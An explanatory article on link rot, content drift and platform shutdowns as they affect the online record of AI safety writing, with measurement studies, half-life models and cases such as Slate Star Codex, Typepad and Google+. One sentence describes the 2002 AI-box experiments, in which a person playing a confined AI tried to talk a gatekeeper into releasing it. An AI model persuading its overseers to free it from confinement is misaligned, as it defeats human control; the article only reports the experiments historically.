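# Link rot and defunct platforms in the online record of AI safety

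## What link rot is and where AI safety writing has been kept

Link rot occurs when a link no longer leads to the page its creator intended. It affects every subject discussed online. In AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, it affects primary sources, because much of the early argument appeared on blogs, mailing lists, forums and wikis, and only some in journals or books.

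One small case comes from Slate Star Codex, a blog that drew many of its readers from the forums where people argued about AI. Its author, Scott Alexander, used a 2014 post, *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, to reply passage by passage to a friend of a friend who had criticised him on Facebook. The quarrel was about political tactics, not AI. The pseudonymous blogger croissanthology reports in *Archiving your own internet* that the Facebook post is lost and that a page which had preserved a little of it now returns a 404 error, so only the passages Alexander quoted remain.

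That part runs to several paragraphs, but it leaves some simple questions unanswered. Alexander summarises the opponent's position as permission to lie, insult and silence people whenever the fight is important enough. In the quoted passages, the opponent writes of weapons, bullets and "war and fire", but never explicitly mentions lying. Alexander may well have had a plainer statement in mind, but only the original could show that. The opponent also refers to Alexander in the third person yet writes "as you say", evidently to somebody else in the thread, whose remark is missing. Several quotations contain ellipses, and a reader can check what was cut from only one of them, because Alexander gives that passage in full near the top of the essay.

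Alexander later explained in a note on the essay that he had replaced his opponent's name with a pseudonym, "Andrew Cord", because the opponent had become somewhat famous. The change protects a person who was only arguing on Facebook, but it also removes a name readers could have used to search for the post. The essay is less likely to be lost than the post, since at least one other website has a copy.

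### What happens when a reader follows a link

Different people control different parts of a web address. *How the web works*, on the developer reference site MDN, divides an address into the protocol (usually "https"), the domain name and the path. In the address of Alexander's essay, the domain name is the blog's, and the path is the date followed by the words of the title.

When a reader clicks a link, the browser first looks up the domain name in the Domain Name System, a directory that matches names to the numerical addresses of servers. It then connects to the server at that address and requests the path. The server returns a three-digit status code, usually with a page, which the browser displays. Code 200 means the request succeeded. Code 301 means the page has moved permanently, and the server sends the new address with it. Code 404 means the server found nothing at that path.

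A link can fail at any of these points. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the lookup finds no server, and every link to that domain fails at once. The reader sees a browser error message but no status code, because no server has responded. Google warns site owners that the missing code makes such failures harder to diagnose. Sometimes a new owner registers the lapsed name, and the lookup then leads to their server, which may return a page of advertisements with code 200.

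A link can also fail when the domain name still points to the right server but the server is switched off or overloaded. The connection then times out, or the server returns code 503, which indicates a temporary fault. Some of these links recover within hours, so a single failed visit is weak evidence that a site is dead.

More often the server works but the path fails, and the reader gets a 404 error. According to MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a server that has deleted a page for good can return 410, "Gone", but a 404 leaves open whether the page moved, disappeared for a while or never existed. Some servers also return 404 in place of 403, "Forbidden", to hide a page from people who lack permission to see it. The Facebook post is called "lost" here only in the sense that the public can't see it, because a deleted post and one restricted to friends can look the same to an outsider.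 Automated checks can also be misleading. A commenter on croissanthology's essay points out that Tumblr, a blogging platform, now blocks simple scraping programs so thoroughly that the site appears to them not to exist.

A redirect, usually a 301, is an instruction from a server that sends a browser from an old address to a new one. If it is set up correctly, the reader may not notice that anything has moved. It works only as long as somebody keeps the old domain registered and a server running behind it. Redirects can also pile up when a site moves repeatedly, and Google's crawler follows only up to ten in a row.

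In principle, a site can reorganise its files without changing any web address, or URI, because the server can map each address to whichever file now holds the text. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, made this argument in 1998 in *Cool URIs don't change*, a guide from the web standards consortium W3C. He saw almost no good reason other than insolvency for a document to vanish, and he blamed much of the link breakage on lack of forethought.

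Some link rot cannot be detected from the status code. In a soft 404, the page is missing but the server returns code 200, which means success. Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) describes the common form, in which a request for a missing page returns the site's home page or an error notice. A site that redirects all its old addresses to its new home page produces the same result.

Content drift occurs when a web address still works but the page no longer shows what the author cited. Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, distinguish it from link rot and use "reference rot" for the two together. They observe that drift seldom bothers people while browsing, because it happens over months or years. Blogs gather comments, project pages change as the project goes on, and authors revise their text. Alexander's substitution of a pseudonym is a mild example,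 since the essay now differs slightly from the text of February 2014. Some drift is normal for cited web pages. *Scholarly Context Adrift*, a 2016 study, found it in about three quarters of the references from scholarly articles that it could compare.

Drift can also make a page false. Berners-Lee had linked to a television station's list of schools closed for snow. During the first big storm of 2000, the address still worked, but the page showed a notice that no closings were in effect. The station had moved the real list to another address and left the old page running without data, and the only clue was a blank where the date should have been.

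Standard link-checking software reads the status code, so it catches 404s and 410s but misses advertising pages on lapsed domains, soft 404s and generic home pages, according to Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *SemLink*. Their program compares the words in and around a link with the title, headings and keywords of the linked page, and scores how well they match. This kind of method should detect a home page that has replaced an article. It would probably miss an author's change to one name in an essay, because the subject is still the same.

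To detect drift of that finer sort, a reader needs an older copy to compare. A snapshot is a saved copy of one page as it stood at one moment, and a web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is a service that stores snapshots and serves them to the public. *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives* (2013) gives the definition in the notation of Memento, a protocol for finding old versions of pages. If R is the original address and tᵢ is a date and time, then a snapshot is

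Mᵢ = R @ tᵢ

and an original may have many snapshots or none. The time is as much a part of the definition as the address. Klein and colleagues criticise earlier studies for counting a reference as safe whenever any snapshot of it existed. A copy taken years after the citation may record the drifted page, so they accept only snapshots from close to the time of the reference. By that standard a copy of Alexander's essay from after the edit cannot stand in for the version that its first readers discussed.

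Facebook pages are hard to archive. *Digital preservation*, a set of working notes on issarice.com, lists the obstacles: scripts change the page after it loads, some text appears only when a person clicks "See more", and many pages require a login. A program that doesn't click or log in can save a post's address without saving its text.

### The places that hold the record

The oldest AI safety writing online is on mailing lists. Subscribers argued about smarter-than-human machines on the Extropians list in the 1990s and later on SL4, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set up in the early 2000s. The public record of those arguments is limited to the messages that each list's host has kept online.

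The group blog Overcoming Bias came next. It opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors, according to a history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning, and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. Many of them belong to the "Sequences", series of posts he meant to be read in order. A new team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017, so the early posts have been hosted on two sites and, on LessWrong, under two different systems.

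The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, but both sites use the same database, so the LessWrong version is not an independent copy.

Personal blogs such as Slate Star Codex and Gwern.net, the site of a pseudonymous essayist, each depend on one person to pay for the domain and keep the server running. They also rely heavily on links to each other and to other sites. In *Archiving URLs*, Gwern counted around 6,800 links to outside pages in March 2011.

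Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, has closed. Yudkowsky wrote many of its alignment pages. Medium and Substack host other people's writing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a long series of posts on Medium, and Alexander has written on Substack since 2021. Some authors on these services use a custom domain, an address they own that points to pages on the company's servers. They can keep the address if they leave the service, but they have to move the pages to a new host.

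Organisations keep the rest on their own sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has published papers, technical reports and a blog that way.

### Why the loss matters for this subject

Klein and colleagues describe protections that journal articles have and these places lack. A digital object identifier, or DOI, gives each article a permanent name, and a central service directs that name to the article's current location. Archiving schemes such as LOCKSS and Portico hold further copies in case a publisher's site disappears. Before the web, a reader following up a reference might have had to visit several libraries, but the volumes were there. When Klein and colleagues wrote, no comparable arrangement existed for what they call "web at large" resources, which include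 blogs, online debates and project sites.

In early AI safety, online resources were often the work itself rather than supporting material for an article, as they are in most sciences. Yudkowsky ran the first AI-box experiments in 2002, in which a person playing a confined AI tried to persuade a gatekeeper, by typed conversation alone, to let it out. Participants announced the results on the SL4 mailing list. Wei Dai first set out updateless decision theory, a proposal for how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choices, in a 2009 LessWrong post, which later academic work cites as the source of the idea. Libraries would not have bought or catalogued either one in its original form.

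Some of the material also appeared in print. According to the EA Forum history, the Sequences came out as a book in 2015, and Yudkowsky released *Inadequate Equilibria* both as posts and as a book in 2017. Other ideas were taken up in academic papers, which are enough for a reader who only wants to know what the idea is, but less useful for finding out who said it first, what the first version left out or how critics responded. The book of the Sequences leaves out the comments, where much of the disagreement took place.

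The risk is also uneven. croissanthology thinks somebody has probably saved most of the pages that Slate Star Codex links to, because Alexander had a large and technically skilled readership, but worries more about lesser-known authors of the same years. The Facebook post fits that worry, even though a famous blog linked to it. croissanthology compares the post's author to Celsus, a second-century critic of Christianity whose book survives only in the passages that the theologian Origen quoted to refute it.

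## How often links die, and how it is measured

Nobody seems to have measured link rot across AI safety writing as a whole. The usable estimates come from studies of the general web, one newspaper and academic papers, and range from a few percent of links to about two thirds. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers sampled and what they counted as dead.

### Web pages and newspaper links

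*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2024) sampled about 91,000 pages from each year from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in all. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved samples of the web since 2008, so each page was known to have existed. The researchers requested every page again in October and early November 2023. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023 were gone. Of all the pages sampled, 16% were missing from sites that otherwise worked and 9% were on domains that had failed entirely, for a total loss of 25%.

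The same study also covered pages that were online in spring 2023. On news sites, 5% of outside links were dead, but 23% of pages had at least one dead link. On English Wikipedia, 11% of reference links were dead, and 54% of pages had at least one dead link in their references. The share of pages affected is usually higher than the share of dead links because a page is counted if even one of its links is dead.

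On the news sites, the typical page had 20 outside links, and researchers checked a random half of them. If the 5% of links that were dead had been spread at random, a page with ten checked links would have had a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of containing at least one. Only 23% of pages did, so dead links must cluster on certain pages, which matters for any forecast that treats links as independent.

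John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard studied the outside links in New York Times online articles from 1996 to mid-2019 and described the results in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2021. The Times gave them about 2.28 million links, of which 72% were deep links, meaning they led to a particular page rather than a site's home page. A script visited each unique deep link and recorded the response. A quarter failed, including 6% of those from 2018, 43% of those from 2008 and 72% of those from 1998. More than half of the articles with deep links had at least one that failed.

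To look for content drift, reviewers then read a random sample of 4,500 links that the script had found working. In 13% of cases, the page no longer showed the information the article had referred to, with the share rising from 4% for links from 2019 to 25% for links from 2009. A 2008 article about a congressional race, for example, linked to a council member's page on the New York City Council site, and that address now shows whoever holds the seat. Since 25% of deep links were dead and 13% of the remaining 75% had drifted, about 35% no longer led to what the reporter had cited.

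The 13% is far below the three quarters that *Scholarly Context Adrift* reports for academic references, probably mostly because the two studies tested for change differently. The Harvard reviewers looked for the relevant information, while the academic study used software to compare the old and new text, so a page could count as changed even if the cited passage was still there. A blog post that had gained a long comment thread might well count as drifted under this stricter test.

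In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam partly repeats the newspaper study. He collected about 88,000 outside links from Times pages published in 2013 and found 40% of them dead. That is close to the 38% for Common Crawl pages of the same year, even though the two samples of roughly decade-old pages are quite different.

Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, found a higher rate of dead links in a much larger sample. They drew 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's index, all first archived between 1996 and 2021, and requested them again in 2023. They followed redirects, but only 35.3% of the addresses led to a working page. The sample goes back further than Common Crawl's, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because about 60% of the addresses first archived between 2012 and 2021 were also dead.

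### Links in academic papers

Papers are convenient for studying link rot because each has a publication date and a fixed text. Klein and colleagues' study remains the largest of links in arXiv papers. arXiv is a public repository where researchers post papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, often before a journal accepts them. Klein and colleagues set aside links to journal articles and checked about a million others. They found that 13% of the links in arXiv papers from 2012 were already dead, compared with 14% for papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical repository, and 22% for papers from the publisher Elsevier.

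Older papers did worse. Of the 1,186 arXiv papers from 1997 that contained such links, 514, or 43%, had at least one dead link when Klein and colleagues checked. The share was 80% for Elsevier papers from that year, though there were only 177 of them. For 2004 the shares were 29% and 57%. Klein and colleagues suggest that arXiv papers did better because few of their links go to the top-level domains that earlier studies had found to decay fastest.

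Later studies focus on links to data and code. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found that about 15% of such links in papers from 2011 no longer worked properly, compared with less than 5% for 2021. Loss rates for older links were higher in software engineering, where *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that 29.8% of the material offered in 2017 was gone, compared with 4.8% for 2022. Losses also varied by host, at 32.6% for temporary file-sharing drives and 11.8% for personal homepages, compared with 9.4% overall. Material on the drives often became unavailable because the sharing period ended, while personal homepages fail when a domain expires or the owner moves on.

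Some links are already dead when they are published. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) covers academic works that cite repositories which have since closed. Almost 37% of the works (2,801) cited material that was already unreachable on the day of publication, in some cases 17 years after the repository had shut. Presumably their authors had copied the reference from an older paper without following it. A count that measures a link's life from publication would treat those links as having died immediately.

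### Why the results differ

Estimates of link loss can differ by a factor of two depending on the sample. Garg and colleagues cite a study by Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search engine marketing, which found that 66% of links from 2013 were dead. Chapekis and colleagues found that 38% of pages from the same year were gone. Andrew Jackson sampled random pages from the UK Web Archive and found that about 40% had disappeared from the live web after two years. The equivalent loss for Common Crawl pages was around a fifth.

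Garg, Alam and colleagues explain how they built their sample in a follow-up paper, *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025), and say that an unbiased sample probably can't exist. They started from a file with every 6,000th line of the archive's index. A few popular domains made up nearly half of it, so they cut those back. The file had few addresses from the 1990s, so they added the home pages of sites whose deeper pages they had already sampled. Home pages last longer than deeper pages, which is likely why nearly half of the addresses from 1996 to 2000 were still alive in 2023, compared with 40% of those from 2012 to 2021.

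The measured rate of link rot also depends on whether a study checks only the original address or searches for the text elsewhere. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) describes an early check of computer science papers in which between 23% and 53% of web addresses were invalid, depending on the year. The researchers then searched for the missing pages, partly by hand, and reduced the share they couldn't find to 3%. Most of the material had moved, so a reader who only clicked the original links would not have found it.

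Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its domain had no entry in the Domain Name System or its server returned one of nine codes, including 404, 410 and 503. They excluded 403 and 429 (too many requests) because these often mean that a site is blocking the checking program, and they counted most timeouts as alive. Garg and colleagues counted timeouts and every code from 400 to 499 as dead, so a page that blocks automated checks could count as alive in the first study and dead in the second.

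In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) shows how much the rule for counting a link as dead can change the result. One sample was 4,795 web addresses from ExpertQA, a collection of AI-written answers whose claims and sources experts had checked. A simple program requested them all in October 2026. If only missing pages and missing domains counted, 11.8% were dead. Including addresses that returned code 200 but led to an error notice, an unrelated page or a domain seller's placeholder raised the figure to 16.0%. Only 52.1% of the addresses returned code 200, so a checker that treated every other outcome as death would have reported about 48% dead.

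Zhang also requested made-up addresses, each ending in sixteen random characters, on about 1,500 sites. Of the sites that responded, 13.1% returned a "soft 404", meaning code 200 for a page that had never existed. Only 42 of these 172 false successes redirected to the home page, so checking for such redirects would have missed most of them. Some showed an ordinary list of articles and read like a normal page. A combination of three simple tests did better: whether the request ended at the home page, whether the result resembled the site's response to another made-up address, and whether it had fewer than 930 characters of text. Together they caught 86% of the useless responses in a sample that also included blocked and half-loaded pages, and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.

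Undetected soft 404s can also be mistaken for content drift. Zhang compared the ExpertQA sources with the passages they had contained in 2023. When every response with code 200 counted as the real page, 21.9% of the citations seemed to have lost their support. Excluding error pages, blocks and unfinished pages lowered the figure to 5.8%.

In the first crawl by Garg and colleagues, in June 2023, 40% of addresses redirected. About half of those that still redirected in September ended at a working page, and a check of status codes would count all of these as live. Many had only moved from an insecure to a secure version of the same address, but others ended at an online pharmacy or Twitter's login page, and 489 led to the "rickrolling" music video.

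Redirects hide many lost personal pages. *Beyond "[at]"* (2026) covers the homepages of 17,712 computer scientists, of which 8.8% were inaccessible. Of the reachable homepages, 26.0% redirected, and 36.1% of those redirects no longer led to a page about the scholar. These lost pages make up about 9% of the reachable homepages, so a checker that accepted any working destination would miss roughly as many losses as it found.

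The blogger behind *How bad is link rot on my blog* (2024) gave up on automatic checking because lapsed domains were showing advertising pages, and went through old links by hand each morning instead. Another blogger used a program for *I looked at 17,702 links I've saved since 2009* and found 25.9% of the links dead, but warned that the count of live links was too high.

**Blocked checkers.** A link checker can also count a living page as dead because the site blocks it. Zhang's simple program got a 401, 403 or 429 from 25.7% of the ExpertQA addresses. Across all of Zhang's samples, a full browser got a code 200 from 43.5% of the pages that had refused the simple program, though some of those responses were themselves block pages. In a check of links to British research software, *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) describes 309 addresses that sent its program through more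 than 30 redirects, and suggests this may have been a defence against scraping.

Link checkers also make smaller mistakes. *Schroedinger's code* (2018), a study of links in astrophysics papers, puts the share of unreachable links at 10.6%. Ten of the failures came from faulty security certificates, and nine of those pages opened normally when a person tried them. The true share lay between 9.5% and 13.2%, depending on which response codes one trusts. The follow-up, *Availability of Hyperlinked Resources in Astrophysics Papers* (2019), reports that some of the dead links worked again a year later. Chapekis and colleagues followed 4.8 million Twitter posts for up to three months in 2023, and 6% disappeared and later returned.

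Soft 404s and spam make link rot look lower than it is, and blocking makes it look higher. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Checking each page by hand would settle most cases, but the Library of Congress (2022) considered this impractical for the more than 58,000 starting addresses in its web collections.

### From a percentage to a half-life

The simplest model of link rot gives every link the same chance p of surviving each year. The share still alive after t years is then

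S(t) = p^t

and the half-life, the time until half the links are dead, is ln(0.5) / ln(p).

For the 2013 pages in the Pew report, S(10) = 0.62. The yearly survival rate is 0.62^(1/10) ≈ 0.953, which means a loss of about 4.7% a year and a half-life of about 14.5 years. Common Crawl usually collected the sampled pages in March and April, and Pew checked them in October, so the interval is nearer ten and a half years. Using that interval gives a loss of 4.5% a year and a half-life of about 15 years.

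The 4.5% annual rate underestimates losses among the newest pages. Pages from spring 2023 were about six months old when checked, and 8% were already gone, but the rate predicts a loss of only a little over 2%. The table applies the same calculation to other years, using the yearly figures from Chapekis and colleagues and rounding ages to the nearest half-year.

| Year of the saved page | Gone by October 2023 | Constant yearly loss that would produce it |
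|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 38% | 4.5% |
| 2015 | 31% | 4.3% |
| 2017 | 26% | 4.5% |
| 2019 | 32% | 8.2% |
| 2021 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 2022 | 15% | 10.3% |
| 2023 | 8% | 15.4% |

Under the model, the rate in the last column should be about the same in every row, but it is more than three times as high for the youngest pages as for the oldest. Ageing can't be the only cause, because losses were higher among pages from 2019 than among those from 2017, which were two years older. The mix of pages Common Crawl collected must have varied from year to year.

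Older research, however, shows the same slowdown in link loss. In a study of medical and scientific journals from the early 2000s, 3.8% of web references were inactive three months after publication, 10% after fifteen months and 13% after twenty-seven. The annual rate of loss was about 14% in the first three months, 6% over the next twelve and 3% over the twelve after that. Wallace Koehler followed a random set of web pages for four years and found that about two thirds of them disappeared, after which the losses levelled off.

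A mixture of short-lived and durable pages would explain this. Suppose that a quarter of all pages are short-lived and lose half their number every year, while the rest lose only 1.8% a year. After six months 8% of the total would be gone, and after ten and a half years 38%, matching the first and last figures in the table. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured two such groups. But the example shows how the overall rate of loss can fall without any page becoming safer, because the short-lived pages disappear early and the durable ones make up a growing share of what remains.

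The newspaper links do not fit this pattern. The share still alive drops from 94% for links from 2018 to 57% for links from 2008, equivalent to a loss of 4.9% a year, and then to 28% for links from 1998, equivalent to 6.9% a year. Links from the 1990s may have done worse because so many sites of that period closed or changed their addresses. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, a study of an online journal about digital libraries, reports that losses rose almost linearly with age, by about 5 percentage points a year, and gives a half-life of ten years.

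Some published half-lives are much shorter and need careful interpretation. Garg and colleagues give 9 years for home pages and 1 year for deep links. They used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics that can include subjects still alive at the end of a study, but they applied it only to the 7.4 million addresses that had already died. Their figures therefore describe the typical lifetime of a dead page, which is necessarily shorter than that of pages in general. Their other data confirm that deep links have a longer half-life. If it were one year, only about 5% of the deep links first archived between 2012 and 2021 would still have worked in 2023, but about 40% did.

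The same limitation affects Garg and colleagues' comparison of periods. They report half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and between six months and three years for those from 2003 to 2021. A page that appeared in 2018 and was dead by 2023 can't have lasted more than five years, whereas one from 1996 could have lasted decades. Page lifetimes may really have shortened, but the reported half-lives would be shorter for recent pages even if they hadn't.

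### Gwern's forecast for 2070

*Archiving URLs* uses the constant-rate model to estimate how many of the links on Gwern's site would still work in 2070. In March 2011 the site had around 2,200 external links, not counting those to Wikipedia. At a loss of 3% a year, the lowest estimate in the literature, each link has a 0.97^59 ≈ 0.166 chance of lasting the 59 years, so roughly 365 would still work.

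The essay also gives a range of 336 to 394, labeled a 95% confidence interval. The code in a footnote computes the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the range covers the middle 90% of outcomes. A 95% interval would run from about 330 to 400. This error matters much less than the two assumptions behind the calculation.

The first is that links die independently, but links to the same domain often fail together. Suppose the 2,200 links went to 220 sites, ten links to each, and each site had the same one-in-six chance of surviving with all its links intact. The expected number of surviving links would still be 365, but the middle 90% of outcomes would run from about 275 to 455, three times as wide as Gwern's range. The real situation is between these two cases. In the Pew sample, failed domains accounted for 9 of the 25 percentage points lost, so about a third of the deaths came in groups.

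The other assumption, the 3% rate, matters more. It predicts a loss of 26% after ten years, but about 40% of both the Common Crawl pages and the newspaper links from 2013 had died after a decade or so. At 4.5% a year, about 150 of Gwern's links would reach 2070. The two-group mixture described above matches the same Pew figures for the oldest and youngest pages but would leave about 565. So ten years of data can't distinguish between 150 survivors and 565, and Gwern's range of 58 links is far too narrow. Gwern also tried a loss of 50% a year, which leaves none, and concluded that it was safest to plan as if no link would survive.

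### Slate Star Codex, gwern.net and the forums

The closest thing to a measurement of link rot on sites near AI safety is a 2026 comparison of Slate Star Codex with gwern.net, described in an essay by croissanthology. croissanthology had Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, build a page comparing the two sites, and reports that Slate Star Codex has "an order of magnitude more rot", or about ten times as much. The ratio is believable, but readers can't check it because the essay doesn't give the percentage of dead links on either site, how many links the model checked or what it counted as dead.

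A tenfold gap between the two sites would not be surprising. Nearly all the links on Slate Star Codex date from before Alexander's move to Substack, so they are more than five years old. Between 26% and 38% of the Common Crawl pages of that age had gone. If about a third of Slate Star Codex's links were dead, a tenth of that rate would be about 3%. That is plausible for gwern.net, because its owner runs a link checker every month and keeps local copies of the pages it links to.

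Still, differences in link age and the blocking of checking programs could exaggerate the ratio. gwern.net continues to gain new links, which have had less time to fail. In the New York Times data, for example, 36% of the links in the Sports section were dead against 13% in The Upshot, a section on politics and statistics, but the Sports links were on average more than twice as old. Many links on gwern.net also now open a copy on the site's own server, which does not block checking programs, while the links on Slate Star Codex go to outside sites, including Tumblr, that may block them. Working links wrongly counted as dead would then add to the count for Slate Star Codex and hardly at all to the count for gwern.net.

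There appears to be no systematic count of dead links on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, apart from a 2011 tally of bad links in the Sequences. None of the studies above sampled either site separately. If the outside links in LessWrong posts from 2013 have died at the same rate as the newspaper's links from that year, about four in ten are dead, but the true share could easily be different. Forum posts link heavily to other posts on the same forum, and those links last as long as the operators keep the old addresses working. Forum posts also link to personal blogs and homepages, which were somewhat more likely than average to have disappeared in the software engineering study.

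## Blogs and social media posts that disappear

A personal site stays online only while somebody renews the domain, somebody pays for the server, and the hosting company stays in business. A social media post costs its author nothing to maintain, but the network decides who can read it and for how long. The reason a page or post became unavailable affects both what a reader finds at the old address and the chances of recovering the text.

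### Lapsed domains and unpaid hosting

Authors often pay one company for the domain and another for the hosting. If only the hosting payments stop, the address still leads to the host's server, and the reader gets an error or a suspension notice. If only the domain lapses, the files may still be on the server, but the address no longer works. In either case the author may still have the text, but a reader may have no way to ask for it, particularly if the author's email address was on the same domain.

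The owner of an expired domain usually has a few weeks to recover it before anyone can register the name. Gwern warns that spammers buy old domains to exploit readers who still arrive through links from other sites. The Million Dollar Homepage, an early web stunt, sold advertising space with links until January 2006. By 2017, at least half of those links were dead or squatted, meaning that someone held the domain but didn't run the original site. A widely cited blog brings a spammer more visitors than an obscure one, so its domain is probably more likely to be taken once it lapses.

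A new owner of a lapsed domain also makes the old text harder to find in a web archive. The archive files snapshots by address and date, so the new owner's advertisements appear in the same series as the original essays. A reader who opens the latest snapshot sees the advertisements and has to go back to a snapshot from before the domain lapsed.

Readers can no longer directly reach Black Belt Bayesian, a blog by Steven Kaas. The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Steven Kaas* marks the link to the blog as broken and directs readers to a December 2016 post on someone else's blog, which lists Internet Archive copies and recommends articles. The entry doesn't specify whether the domain or the hosting failed. Some of the text survives, but reaching it through the entry depends on the forum, Google's Blogspot, which hosts the list, and the Internet Archive, which holds the articles. Readers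 who follow an old link to the blog from another site aren't directed to the archived copies.

### Authors who die, lose interest or delete their work

Robert Bradbury's paper "Matrioshka Brains" comes from early transhumanism, a movement that hopes to extend human abilities through technology. A matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer made of nested shells around a star, which would run on nearly all of the star's power. Transhumanists had earlier imagined "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Bradbury (1999) objected that one could not use all of a star's power without melting. If it were even fairly solid, it would also waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

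The paper is dated 21 July 1999, fifteen days after the message. Bradbury kept it on aeiveos.com, the domain he also used for email. That page is now offline, and Gwern, who knew of no mirror, put a PDF copy on gwern.net. Bradbury died in 2011, but it isn't clear whether the page was still up then.

People now cite Gwern's copy instead of the original. The *Matrioshka brain* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which reproduces the Wikipedia article as of March 2026, links to the PDF on gwern.net as its reference for Bradbury's paper. Readers coming from Wikipedia may never notice that the original is gone, but an old link to aeiveos.com leads to a failed page, and anyone who follows it has to search for the title.

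The mailing-list message survived because a list sends each message to every subscriber, and any of them can keep the whole archive. A copy is now on the website diyhpl.us. Bradbury was replying to someone with an address at GeoCities, a free web host that Yahoo closed in 2009, so the exchange has outlasted both correspondents' web services. Blogs have no such built-in distribution, though readers may save copies.

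Gwern uses the "bus factor", the number of people who would have to be hit by a bus before a project failed, to discuss an author's death. For most personal sites, that number is one. Even if an author keeps careful backups, the heirs might not find them or understand how to use them. Gwern therefore recommends also placing copies with the Internet Archive, where strangers already know how to look and tools exist for downloading a whole domain.

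Bloggers who lose interest seldom announce it, so neglect is harder to document than a blogger's death. A neglected site may stay up for years with nobody to notice a hacked server or an expired payment card. Deletion is more abrupt and can remove a post before anyone has saved it.

Michael Anissimov deleted a post from his blog, Accelerating Future, after malware infected its server. The blog covered the technological singularity, the idea that machines smarter than humans would bring sudden and extreme change. Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and a biography on The World Transformed credits the blog with over 100,000 visitors a month. He wrote about the malware and joked that The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, would treat his ignorance of viruses as evidence against the singularity.

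A writer at The New Atlantis quoted the joke and denied having made any such argument. An update to the reply reports that Anissimov then edited his post several times without noting the changes, removed the joke and apparently deleted the post within an hour or two. Readers can still check what the journal had argued, because its earlier posts are titled and archived, but not what else Anissimov wrote or what his edits changed. Other entries in the same archive, listed alongside *There Is No 'Undo' Button for the Singularity*, answer his posts on "morphological freedom" and his claim that everyone is now a transhumanist. A reader with only these replies would know his views mainly through people who disagreed with them.

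An author who takes work down can restore it later if they have kept the text. Scott Alexander did this with Slate Star Codex, which he removed in 2020.

### When the hosting company closes

Typepad, a paid blogging service, opened in 2003 and closed on 30 September 2025. Slashdot's *Typepad is Shutting Down* reproduced the announcement on 28 August, so customers had about a month's notice. The company had stopped accepting new customers in 2020, but according to Engadget's *Early blogging service Typepad is shutting down for good*, a customer who asked in March 2025 was told that there were "no plans" to end support for existing users.

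After the deadline, customers could not log in or export anything. heise online's *A veteran of the blogging scene* reported that the company had stopped taking payments and promised to refund any excess, but also said it would permanently delete the accounts. An author who missed the announcement, or had died before it, had no later chance to recover the blog from the company.

Typepad exported each blog as a single text file that WordPress and some other platforms can import. A commenter on Tsai's *Typepad Shutting Down* (2025) pointed out that the file left out images and PDFs. Authors had to download those separately and then edit the links in their posts. Otherwise, an imported post would still refer to image files on Typepad's servers and would look complete until those servers shut down. For a technical post, the missing file might be the diagram or paper under discussion.

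Whether authors could keep their old addresses depended on who owned the domain. Typepad controlled addresses ending in typepad.com, so authors could move their text but not keep those addresses. Authors with a custom domain could keep theirs, as one law blog with about 5,000 posts did. The commenter on Tsai's post redirected some old blogs to the Wayback Machine, which means the author no longer has to host them but readers can see only what the archive captured.

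Outside efforts to save the blogs began quickly. By 5 September, Ridge (2025), in *Saving British Typepad sites to the UK web archive*, was asking British users and their acquaintances to propose sites for preservation. A national archive can preserve only part of an international service, and such a call works best for blogs whose owners or readers are still paying attention. Some bloggers had already lost a host. Warner Crocker, whom Tsai quotes, began blogging on Windows Live Spaces, which closed before Typepad did.

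### Social networks and login pages

Google+ is an example of a whole social network going behind a login page and then disappearing. Google announced in October 2018 that it would close the consumer version by the end of August 2019, then found another security bug and moved the date up to April. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies sites before they close, recorded the last hours on its page *Google+*. From about 15:40 UTC on 2 April 2019, requests for pages began to return either a closure notice or a redirect to Google's login page. By 16:55, virtually every request led to the login page.

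That redirect misleadingly suggests that people with an account can still see the post, when logging in would no longer bring back the public page. The suggestion was partly true for a few months, because Google had warned that deletion would take time and that some business customers might still see consumer posts. A link checker can also wrongly count such a post as available, as with the redirects to Twitter's login page that Garg and colleagues found.

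The closure also affected blogs that had never moved. Some bloggers had used Google+ for comments on their own sites, and Google began deleting all of those comments on 2 April. A post could therefore stay online at its original address but lose the discussion below it.

Two months before Google+ closed, *Google+ Is Being Shuttered, Have We Preserved Enough of It?* (2019), by the web archiving research group WS-DL, estimated that the Internet Archive and Archive.today held less than 1% of Google+, even counting only active profiles. Google had not asked archives to exclude the site. Most profiles were empty, but the rest still held an enormous amount of material, and some content needed special software to capture.

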